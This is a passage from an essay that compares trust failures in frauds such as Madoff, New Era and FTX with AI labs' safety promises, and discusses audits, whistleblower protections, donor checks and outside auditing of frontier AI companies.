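| Baptist Foundation | Pastors, Arthur Andersen | Safe savings that support Baptist causes | Read the public accounts of ALO, a major debtor | Dee Griebel | Andersen never called her back | State order and bankruptcy in 1999, prison |
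| Madoff | Fellow trustees, feeder funds, past SEC examinations | Steady gains from shares and options | Ask DTC what shares he held | Nobody; Harry Markopolos tested the options figures instead | The SEC mostly accepted Madoff's answers | Confession and arrest in 2008, prison |
| FTX | Effective altruist leaders, investors | Customers' deposits are safe | Ask about the board, the accounts and the finance chief | Nobody in the movement, as far as is known | Leaders heard former colleagues' warnings in 2018 and kept supporting him | Customer run in 2022, prison |
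| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, safety researchers who joined | A fifth of its computing for safety | Have an accountant report the yearly share | Nobody | Altman restated the promise in different terms | Continues |
| Anthropic | Early investors, former colleagues | It will pause if safeguards fall behind | Compare each version of the policy | Journalists and critics | Anthropic defended the change | Continues |
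| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, more than 60 mathematicians | An independent test of AI | Ask who paid and who has the answers | A contractor | Epoch apologised and published the terms | Epoch now discloses OpenAI's access |

### How the checks got skipped

Most of the people in the second column knew something true about the person or organisation they supported, but rarely what mattered. Merkin's fellow trustees knew that he seemed to make money for Yeshiva, and the mathematicians knew that their problems were hard. Neither fact showed whether Madoff made any trades or whether OpenAI had the answers.

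People also assumed that someone else had checked. Peter Sorensen, a board member of a ministry that lost money in New Era, had doubts at first, but the board did not act on them because, he told Christianity Today, "Bennett passed muster with so many people we looked up to." William Simon, one of those people, later said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he "was fooled."

Game theorists call this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n organisations face the same possible fraud, that any one of them can expose it at a cost of c, and that each loses L if nobody does. An organisation is indifferent between checking and waiting when c equals L times the chance that none of the others checks. If each checks with probability q, that gives:

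(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = c / L

Suppose a check costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. With two organisations, each checks 90% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1%. With 180, roughly the number of evangelical groups involved in New Era, each checks only about 1.3% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is almost 10%. The model understates the risk because it assumes that whoever finds the fraud tells everyone. In practice, New Era threatened to exclude organisations that asked questions, and most of the firms that saw through Madoff kept their conclusions to themselves.

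The people who judged the warnings often stood to lose by believing them. Spring Arbor's officials were relying on New Era's money when Meyer told them it was a fraud. Wesley Willmer of Biola University rejected the charge that such organisations were greedy, telling Christianity Today that all the ones he knew of were trying to meet legitimate needs. He may well be right, but an honest college president can still find reasons to doubt a warning that threatens the scholarship fund. Bennett even bought a stake in his own accounting firm, according to Christianity Today. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. The labs have a similar conflict of interest when they decide whether their own models are safe enough to release.

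Resignations were among the strongest warning signs, but colleagues attributed them to personal conflicts. Phoenix New Times reports that loyalists at the Baptist Foundation dismissed the staff who had resigned as misinformed troublemakers. Some of effective altruism's leaders treated the 2018 walkout at Alameda as an ordinary start-up quarrel. Professionals sometimes leave without explaining why, which also keeps others from learning of the problem. In 1986 Andersen stopped auditing American Continental. It did not warn the elderly investors who bought the company's bonds, on which American Continental later defaulted. A partner who had worked on those audits later ran the Baptist Foundation's audits.

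The people who left Alameda could not have seen what FTX later did, as one of them notes in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*. Their warnings were partly about Bankman-Fried's character, and such warnings are hard to pass on because the listener has to trust the person giving them. Anyone can repeat a check on a record, so although Meyer failed to persuade his own college, a reporter could read the same tax returns. Even a warning that seems to achieve little can improve the records. In 1993 somebody wrote to the Pennsylvania attorney general's office about New Era, and the inquiry that followed eventually led New Era to register with the IRS. Its tax return for that year gave Meyer his best evidence.

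In several cases, people relaxed an ordinary precaution for someone they knew or admired. Yeshiva let its investment chairman manage some of its money. MacAskill reportedly helped investigate his friend Bankman-Fried. Epoch accepted a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on FrontierMath.

Enforcing the rule is not always enough, though. The IRS refused New Era's first application for tax-exempt status because it had no independent board, so Bennett sent a list of directors who had not agreed to serve, and a phone call to any of them would have exposed him.

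### A ledger and a promise

Bennett's claim was false when he made it, and the right document could prove that. But the most important assurances from AI labs concern what they will do later. No record in 2023 could have shown whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, because Anthropic had not yet decided. A careful reader could at most have asked how easily the company could change the policy.

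Some of the labs' claims, however, are about the present, such as the share of computing that OpenAI gives to safety, the result of a safety test, and who owns FrontierMath's answers. Outsiders could have checked these much as an auditor checks a bank balance if the companies had opened their records. These claims are the closest parallel to the frauds, and the labs have the weakest excuse for leaving them unchecked.

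A Ponzi scheme also has to end when the new money runs out, but nothing similar settles a dispute over a lab's promises. A company can reword a promise every few years and stay in business, so valid criticism may never be confirmed by a bankruptcy, and mistaken critics can repeat their accusation indefinitely.

The labs' critics are much more public than the people who doubted Madoff or New Era. They sign their names, many have worked at the companies they criticise, and the companies often reply. This makes it less likely that a problem known to many insiders will stay hidden, though OpenAI's exit agreements kept some insiders quiet until 2024. But being public does not give the critics access to internal records.

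Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the closest a court has come to judging the labs' leaders on these matters. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and his deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control the company (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

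The verdict is no evidence either way on whether OpenAI kept faith with its donors. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Such deadlines are hard to apply to promises about long-term conduct, because an organisation can move away from a promise so gradually that nobody is sure when it broke it.

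### Cases chosen because they failed

All seven cases are in the table because something went wrong or because people accused someone of wrongdoing, so they cannot show how often trusted leaders turn out to be dishonest. They also cannot show whether the steps that preceded these failures are less common when things go well. For example, respected people often vouch for honest charities too.

Measuring how common fraud is requires estimating how much of it goes undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to make that estimate. In late 2001, a scandal broke at Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, and all of Andersen's clients then had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, searched those companies for the next scandal.

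The researchers compared 353 large American companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 others. They counted only misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed everything. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then:

discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at Andersen's former clients

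Their best estimate is that 33% of frauds are normally caught (95% confidence interval 24 to 45%), so about two in three stay hidden. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of the other companies were committing a securities fraud that was later caught. Dividing that by 0.33 gives roughly 10% committing fraud, caught or not, and the researchers put the range at 7 to 14%.

The true rate of fraud is higher if some fraud at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden even after Enron, and lower if those companies were unusually dishonest. From 2004 to 2006 they were caught about as often as other companies, which makes unusual dishonesty less likely. The estimated share of fraud that comes to light ranges from 29%, based on frauds that auditors detected, to 52%, based on cases the SEC pursued. The researchers use "fraud" loosely, because the companies settled before a court could rule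 on intent. In some cases the accounts were correct but the company hid something else, as when the auction house Sotheby's did not tell shareholders that it was fixing prices.

The 10% figure describes large listed companies with audited accounts and a regulator. Churches, cryptocurrency exchanges and AI labs may have higher or lower rates of fraud, and misleading shareholders is a different offence from weakening a safety policy. Anthropic's stock market listing does not give it a one in ten chance of being a fraud in any sense its safety critics mean. But the figure makes it harder to treat fraud as too rare to check for. Raising the chance of fraud from 1.3% to 10% in the earlier calculation about vetting FTX would increase the expected saving from $325,000 to $2.5 million. The real saving would be lower, because most of the frauds behind the 10% are much smaller than FTX's.

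A base rate also helps show which warning signs deserve attention. Imagine 1,000 organisations, of which 100 are frauds. Respected people endorse 90 of the frauds and 810 of the 900 honest organisations. An endorsed organisation has a 10% chance of being a fraud (90 out of 900), the same as before the endorsement. Now suppose 60 of the frauds and 45 of the honest organisations refuse to say who holds the money. An organisation that refuses has a 57% chance of being a fraud (60 out of 105).

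These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have collected the real ones for charities or AI labs. But endorsement is so common that it is probably weak evidence of whether an organisation is honest, while an honest organisation can usually answer a simple question about where its money is.

Some comparisons within the cases avoid part of the problem. UJA-Federation and Yeshiva had the same investment chairman but different rules, and Biola used escrow while other colleges gave their money to New Era. These comparisons are better evidence for those precautions than more examples of failure would be, though there are only a few.

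### What trust earns

Responding to these cases by trusting nobody would also be expensive for a community. *The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) compared trust and household income among about 102,000 people in the European Social Survey, who rated how far most people can be trusted on a scale from 0 to 10. Income rose with trust up to about 7 and then fell. After adjusting for education, age, employment and other differences, people who answered 0 earned 14% less than those at the peak, a gap about as large as the income gain from a university degree in the same data. People who answered 10 earned 7.3% less than those at the peak.

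Their explanation is a simple model. An investor has a sum E and hands over part of it, S, to a partner. An honest partner pays back γf(S), and a cheat keeps everything. The true share of honest partners is π, but the investor believes it is τ, and chooses S to maximise:

E − S + τγf(S)

Average income is highest when τ equals π, so that the investor's belief is correct. For example, let E be 100, let an honest partner pay back 20√S, and let 70% of partners be honest. The investor's best choice is then to hand over 100τ², with these results:

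| Share he believes honest | Hands over | Ends with, if the partner is honest | Ends with, if cheated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 16 | 164 | 84 | 140 |
| 70% | 49 | 191 | 51 | 149 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 0 | 140 |

In this example, as in the survey, trusting no one leaves a person much worse off than trusting everyone. But someone who trusts everyone does exactly as well on average as someone who believes that only 40% of people are honest, and ends up with nothing three times in ten. That risk is easier to bear for someone with hundreds of partners than for a movement that depends on one donor.

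The survey evidence is limited because it measures trust in people generally, not in leaders. High earners may also trust others because life has treated them well, which could explain why income rises with trust, but not why it falls at the highest levels of trust. Butler and colleagues also found that more trusting people were more likely to have been cheated by banks, tradesmen and sellers of food or second-hand goods. The best level of trust was usually above average. In a country where the average answer was 5, they put it at 6.7, so most people there would have gained from trusting others more.

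Effective altruists had the same argument after FTX collapsed. *Keep EA high trust*, a forum post written in the following months, argues that distrust makes it harder to cooperate and delegate, burdens people with approvals and reports, and demoralises them. Its author admits to knowing many people in the movement's organisations. The post argues that people should trust these organisations more because months of hostile questions had found nothing worse than bad decisions made for good reasons, lapses of judgment and honest disagreements.

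One reader replied that high trust does little harm in good times and a lot when a bad actor turns up. A former hedge fund manager compared it to selling options that insure other investors against a crash, which brings in steady income until a crash causes losses that many sellers don't survive. The author accepted that low trust protects against disaster but has continuing drawbacks, and thought the risk of high trust might be worth taking even though "being high-trust means you can get suckered."

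Another reader objected that lawyers' advice had kept most of the facts out of public view, so the absence of bad findings meant little. This is the strongest reply. The Charity Commission's later findings support the post on the question of honesty, but they did not cover the 2018 warnings.

The author and the critics disagree less about checking than the title suggests, because the post also recommends "trust but verify". It advises people who ask hard questions to say that they have no particular reason for suspicion, and readers to change their opinion of an organisation because of what a check finds, not because someone is checking.

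## How institutions can make checking routine

Asking a friend for proof can sound like an accusation, and asking a rich donor for it may lose the donation. An organisation can remove much of this awkwardness by requiring the same check of everybody, because then a request doesn't imply distrust of the person asked. UJA-Federation's rule against committee members managing its money kept it out of Merkin's fund even though some board members wanted to invest. Regulators, accountants and charities have tried many such rules, and most have failed at least once, usually in ways that AI safety organisations could learn from.

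### Keeping the money with someone else

Madoff both invested and held his clients' money. Usually a custodian, such as a bank, holds the assets and reports to the client directly.

The SEC rewrote its custody rule in December 2009, a year after Bernard Madoff's arrest. Advisers who control clients' assets must now generally keep them with a qualified custodian, and must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends clients statements at least every three months. An independent accountant makes an unannounced check each year, on a date that varies, to confirm that the assets exist. The accountant must report any serious discrepancy to the SEC within one business day of finding it. Advisers who act as their own custodian also need a yearly report on their internal controls.

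Surprise matters in an audit because a fraudster who knows the date can borrow money or forge records in time. There is some evidence that surprise audits reduce losses. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. According to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, from the accounting firm Porte Brown, the median loss was 50% lower in organisations that held surprise audits. But the audits weren't randomly assigned, and organisations that hold them are probably better run in other ways.

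The SEC's rule also has a gap, because an investment fund can avoid the surprise visit by sending its investors audited accounts each year. Well-known firms did such audits for several of Madoff's feeder funds and did not discover that his trades were fictitious.

Charities can apply the same principle to pledges. In 2022 some of Effective Ventures' projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent. A charity that plans to hire staff relying on a five-year pledge could ask the donor to put the whole sum into an independent fund first. This protects the charity if the donor goes broke or changes his mind, but not if he stole the money, because his creditors may demand it back.

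For AI labs, information is usually what needs to be kept out of reach. Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI for this reason. Surprise tests could also help. For example, an outside assessor could check OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a model by ordering a halt on a day the assessor chooses.

### Auditors and accreditors

In October 2002, a few months after Arthur Andersen settled with the Baptist Foundation's investors, the American accountants' institute issued a new standard on fraud, known as SAS 99. It tells auditors to keep in mind that fraud is possible however honest the managers seem and however well past audits have gone. In practice the audit team has to do several things:

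- discuss how this client's managers could commit a fraud and hide it
- question people outside the finance department
- presume that reported income may be false, unless there is a good reason not to
- test the accounting entries that managers could have used to get around controls
- vary its tests so that the client cannot predict them

An audit team that had done this at the Baptist Foundation would have had to ask how insiders' companies with no employees could pay their debts.

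The standard can't make auditors take the required discussion seriously. FTX is the most relevant example. Prager Metis audited the accounts of its international exchange and gave a clean opinion. In September 2024 the SEC accused the firm of falsely claiming to have followed auditing standards and of failing to understand the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the findings. A charity that had asked FTX for audited accounts in early 2022 could have received them and felt reassured.

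Accreditation goes further than an audit because it also covers how an organisation governs itself. ECFA, founded in 1979, accredits evangelical charities. It requires members to have a board with an independent majority and to open their accounts to outside accountants and the public, but several members still put money into New Era.

ECFA's requirements covered its members' own accounts, but not the organisations holding their money. New Era could not produce acceptable audited statements, so it would not have qualified for membership, but nothing obliged members to hold it to the same standard. Albert Meyer told Christianity Today, "There is simply no substitute for certified, audited financial statements." After the Baptist Foundation and FTX, that looks too optimistic about what audits can do. Still, a rule that members could deposit money only with audited organisations would have kept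 them all out of New Era and cost them almost nothing.

The losses also show that donors can learn little from one organisation's certificate about the others it deals with. Soon after the collapse, ECFA's recovery group had 153 organisations, of which 57 had received more than they put in and 61 had lost money. Enterprise Development International, one of those that had gained, had never invested in New Era but felt morally bound to repay more than $156,000 in unsolicited grants that it had already spent.

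The same limit will apply to any seal of approval for AI labs. A certificate that a company followed its own safety framework would not show the public whether the framework was any good.

### Where tips come from

In ACFE's cases, tips uncovered 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers gave almost a third. Tips have been the most common detection method in every edition of ACFE's report since 1996.

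Large corporate frauds show a similar pattern, although employees matter less. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at big American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. They also found that money makes a difference. In health care, where American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the employees the researchers could identify said they had lost their jobs or suffered in some other way.

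Hotlines seem to help. In the cases behind ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), organisations with a hotline lost a median of $100,000 and took a median of 12 months to find the fraud. The medians for those without one were $200,000 and 18 months. But organisations with hotlines may simply be better managed. Hotlines may also attract reports of small frauds that other organisations never discover, which would lower the median loss without preventing any fraud.

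By contrast, background checks before hiring seem to catch few fraudsters. ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports from ACFE's data that 88% of fraudsters who went through a pre-employment check showed no red flags. Only 4% had an earlier fraud conviction. These figures understate what screening does because they leave out dishonest applicants whom the checks kept out. But most people who steal from an employer had nothing on record when they were hired, so an organisation that checks people only when hiring them will usually miss them.

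ACFE's figures have an important limit here because they describe people who cheated their own organisations, while Madoff, Bennett and Bankman-Fried ran theirs. A hotline is useless against a leader's fraud if the reports go to that leader. Even in ACFE's cases, frauds by owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, more than nine times the figure for ordinary employees.

Organisations also keep frauds quiet after finding them. ACFE's investigators referred only 54% of cases to the police. Among the organisations that did not refer cases, 35% mentioned fear of bad publicity. Wally Erickson had a kinder reason for not warning other charities about Bennett, but his silence also left the next victim unwarned.

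A useful reporting channel has to lead to someone the leader doesn't control, and preferably someone who isn't his friend. In 2018 the people who left Alameda mostly took their warnings to Bankman-Fried's friends. Effective Ventures has rebuilt its own channel with this in mind. Staff can now write anonymously to the trustees, and can choose between contacts who are closer to or further from effective altruism. The charity doesn't promise complete secrecy, because investigators sometimes have to reveal who made a complaint in order to pursue it.

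### What the law protects

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while much of what worries AI researchers is still legal. Unlike a bookkeeper who finds forged invoices, a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to train often can't name a crime.

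New laws address this only in part:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
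| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, or a specific and substantial danger the company has not dealt with appropriately |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, the police, Congress, or people in the company who can act |

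California's law protects the narrowest group of people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number who qualify. An engineer outside the safety team who finds hidden test results may not be covered. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

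Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back it, but according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, it had not moved beyond the committee a year later. The bill would give workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double the pay they had lost. They would need to show only that their warning contributed to the company's action against them, and a confidentiality agreement could not be used against them once they had made a protected report.

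In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several weaknesses. A worker who reports a danger would also have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. This phrase is new to federal whistleblower law, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however weak. The bill doesn't explicitly cover equity, although in 2024 Kokotajlo had to choose between his right to criticise OpenAI and nearly $2 million in equity. It also leaves out people who work for evaluators such as METR, because they have no employment contract with the lab.

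They propose that if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected warning, courts should presume that the warning was the reason unless the company proves otherwise. This would help in disputes like the one in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and she has no easy way to prove its motive. The presumption would also protect some people who deserved to be fired, but only until the company showed its evidence, which a company with a good reason should be able to do.

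Neither the Californian law nor the federal bill protects disclosures to outside evaluators, so it is not clear that either would have helped Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October after a dispute about what he told METR. This gap will matter more as labs let more evaluators in, because evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them.

### When volunteers investigate

The AI safety community has no regulator for disputes inside its organisations, so volunteers sometimes investigate them. In 2023 a member of the team that runs LessWrong investigated Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, after former workers complained about their pay and treatment. He spent hundreds of hours on it over several months, and paid two sources $5,000 each for the risk they were taking.

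Shortly before publication, Nonlinear asked for another week to gather evidence against the claims and threatened to sue if he went ahead. He published in September without waiting. In December Nonlinear published a very long reply, with screenshots and messages, disputing most of the accusations. Some readers who had believed the original post then thought he should have given Nonlinear the extra week, while others found the reply unconvincing. No court or independent body has settled who was right.

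The dispute is little help in deciding which charity to trust, but it shows how hard such an inquiry can be on both sides. The investigator lost much of his working year, and the accused spent three months answering in front of people who had already formed an opinion. A fixed procedure would have helped both. If everybody had known in advance that the accused gets, say, two weeks to respond to a written list of claims, the investigator's refusal to wait could not have become an issue, and Nonlinear could not have delayed him indefinitely by asking for more time.

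A professional inquiry is more orderly than one run by a volunteer on a forum, but much more expensive. The Mintz investigation of Effective Ventures and related legal work cost over $750,000. A law firm also has a duty to its client, and the community still lacks an investigator whom both accusers and accused would accept.

### Conflict rules and better boards

Before FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures' trustees seldom discussed its policy on conflicts of interest, and it was not their habit to suggest that a colleague leave the room. Effective Ventures (2024) says that it began its reforms before the Charity Commission opened its inquiry. The main ones are:

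- **Declarations.** New trustees fill in forms about their investments, gifts and close relationships. The boards ask for conflicts again at every vote and send a reminder each year.
- **Executives.** Each of the two charities, British and American, hired a chief executive. Volunteer trustees had been making executive decisions for about a dozen projects.
- **New trustees.** Both boards have changed completely since the collapse. Candidates now have to name possible scandals in their own past, and the charity contacts people who have worked with them besides the referees they suggest.
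- **Objections.** The heads of the charity's projects hear who the finalists are and can object before the appointment.

References that the candidate did not choose are the most valuable item on the list, because they would include people like the managers who resigned from Alameda. But CEA's trustees reportedly discussed complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and took no action, so a procedure for collecting objections must also require someone to answer them in writing.

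The stricter rules have their own problems. By 2024 the American board had four members and the British board three, and some people inside the charity worried that trustees were recusing themselves too often. If two of three trustees recuse themselves, one person decides. People who understand effective altruism well enough to govern its charities also tend to have friends in the organisations they fund or regulate, so a board that excluded everyone with such ties would lose most of its expertise. Even the reformed charity had to make exceptions. Its American chief executive also ran CEA, its best-known project, because a long search had found nobody suitable to replace him.

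Effective Ventures eventually went further and began closing itself down, and its projects are becoming independent organisations with their own boards. While they shared a legal entity, a lawsuit over one project's donor threatened all the others, and even unaffected projects couldn't speak freely because of caution about FTX. Separation limits how many projects a single bad donor can harm, though it doesn't make any of them more honest.

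### What a donor check is worth

Effective Ventures also began checking the background of everyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000, an amount equal to less than 0.1% of what it received in 2023. It keeps a list of people whose money it will not take, and at least one project decided against approaching a donor as a result. The database it uses relies mostly on past prosecutions and published reports of wrongdoing. The charity's leaders thought this process would probably not have detected the fraud at FTX, because Bankman-Fried had no record to find.

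Whether such a check is worthwhile also depends on what the charity does when it finds something. Suppose that a charity is considering a donor who offers $20 million, and that there is a 2% chance that the money comes from fraud. If it does, the charity will lose $30 million, because it will have to return a gift it has already spent, pay lawyers and dismiss staff. A $50,000 check catches 40% of frauds. The expected saving is:

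0.02 × 0.40 × $30 million = $240,000

That leaves $190,000 after paying for the check. But checks also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flags 1% of honest donors and the charity refuses their money, the expected cost is:

0.98 × 0.01 × $20 million = $196,000

The check now loses money. If the charity instead pauses to look more closely after a warning, and the delay costs $1 million, the false alarms cost only 0.98 × 0.01 × $1 million = $9,800.

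| What the charity does after a warning | Expected saving | Price of the check | Cost of false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the gift | $240,000 | $50,000 | $196,000 | −$6,000 |
| Delays it and investigates | $240,000 | $50,000 | $9,800 | +$180,200 |

A charity that refuses gifts from flagged donors can tolerate a false alarm rate of just under 1%, while one that only delays those gifts can tolerate about 19%, so it can ask many more awkward questions. Among 1,000 donors, 20 of them frauds, a check with the lower rate would flag eight of the frauds and about ten honest people. Since more than half of the flagged donors would have done nothing wrong, charities have good reason not to publish their names or treat a flag as proof of fraud.

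These figures are invented, and the second row assumes that a closer look always gets the answer right. It also omits the donors who take offence at a delay and leave. However, $20 million overstates the wider cause's loss when an honest donor goes elsewhere, since he may give the money to a similar charity.

Several charities could share one check. If ten of them split the price, each would pay $5,000, and even the policy of refusing flagged donors would come out $39,000 ahead. Sharing also reduces the temptation to wait for somebody else to do the work. But if the checker were careless or friendly with the donor, all ten charities would make the same mistake.

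### Promises with a date and a number

A check of this kind cannot catch a lab that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind. The lab can, however, make the promise easier to test. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety had a number and a deadline but no definition and nobody to measure it. A version that outsiders could check might read like this:

> In 2027, at least 10% of the chip-hours we use will go to the research projects on the attached list. An outside accounting firm will publish the actual share by March 1, 2028. We will announce any change to this promise 90 days before it takes effect.

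An outsider could check whether the lab had kept this promise without having to trust anyone who works there. The promise would still have flaws, since a lab could fill the list with routine product testing or use the chips for poor research. The notice period may be the most useful part. Anthropic was open about dropping its commitment to pause, but it announced the change only after making the decision. With 90 days' notice, employees and investors who had relied on that commitment could have argued against the change while it was still possible to stop it.

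California's SB 53 goes some of the way towards making checking routine. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about whether they are following it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies collect evidence and verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

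This approach depends on the state having staff who can do the checking and penalties large enough to matter to a company. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than two hours' revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Gitau and colleagues propose capping fines for retaliation against whistleblowers at 1% of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for the same company.

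The Carnegie report also illustrates how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one of its authors has moved to Anthropic, two have moved to Coefficient Giving, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Another author has joined the California emergency office that receives the labs' incident reports. The report lists all these moves on its opening pages, so readers can take them into account.

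### Choosing the auditors

Strong evidence on outside audits comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

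The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A second technician can also repeat a reading from a chimney far more easily than a judgment about whether an AI model is safe. But the experiment is unusually direct evidence that an auditor's findings depend on who picks and pays him, and that a regulator can change this without recruiting more honest auditors.

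AI companies are about to hire auditors under the older arrangement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. With so little time, each company will probably turn to people it already knows. Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model without approval. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

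The companies have also been discussing a body of their own to check them. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers must join and that regulates them under the SEC's supervision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on September 15 that OpenAI had confirmed the talks. According to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

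By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to go ahead with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do if a company ignored it.

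The plan lacks the supervision and compulsory membership that give FINRA its force. Even with them, self-regulation has a mixed record. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, missed Madoff's fraud although it held options records that could have exposed it.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same plan, 李 (2026) adds that the working group had not agreed on whether the body should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear the big labs would use the standards to keep competitors out.

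The possible scientific advisers raise a more familiar problem, conflicts of interest. The candidates, some of whom had not yet been approached, included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. Both would be well qualified. But Barnes would be helping to set the standards for certifying auditors while running an organisation that might need the certificate, and Christiano's foundation owns a large part of one of the companies under review. The body could handle these conflicts with the rules Effective Ventures adopted, if enough members remained after recusals.

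A standards body can achieve little, whoever runs it, unless failed tests have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would add common ways of measuring, a channel for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Arizona's regulators said the Baptist Foundation refused requests from its auditor, Andersen, and still passed. If a lab can do the same with its safety auditor, the audit is not a real check.
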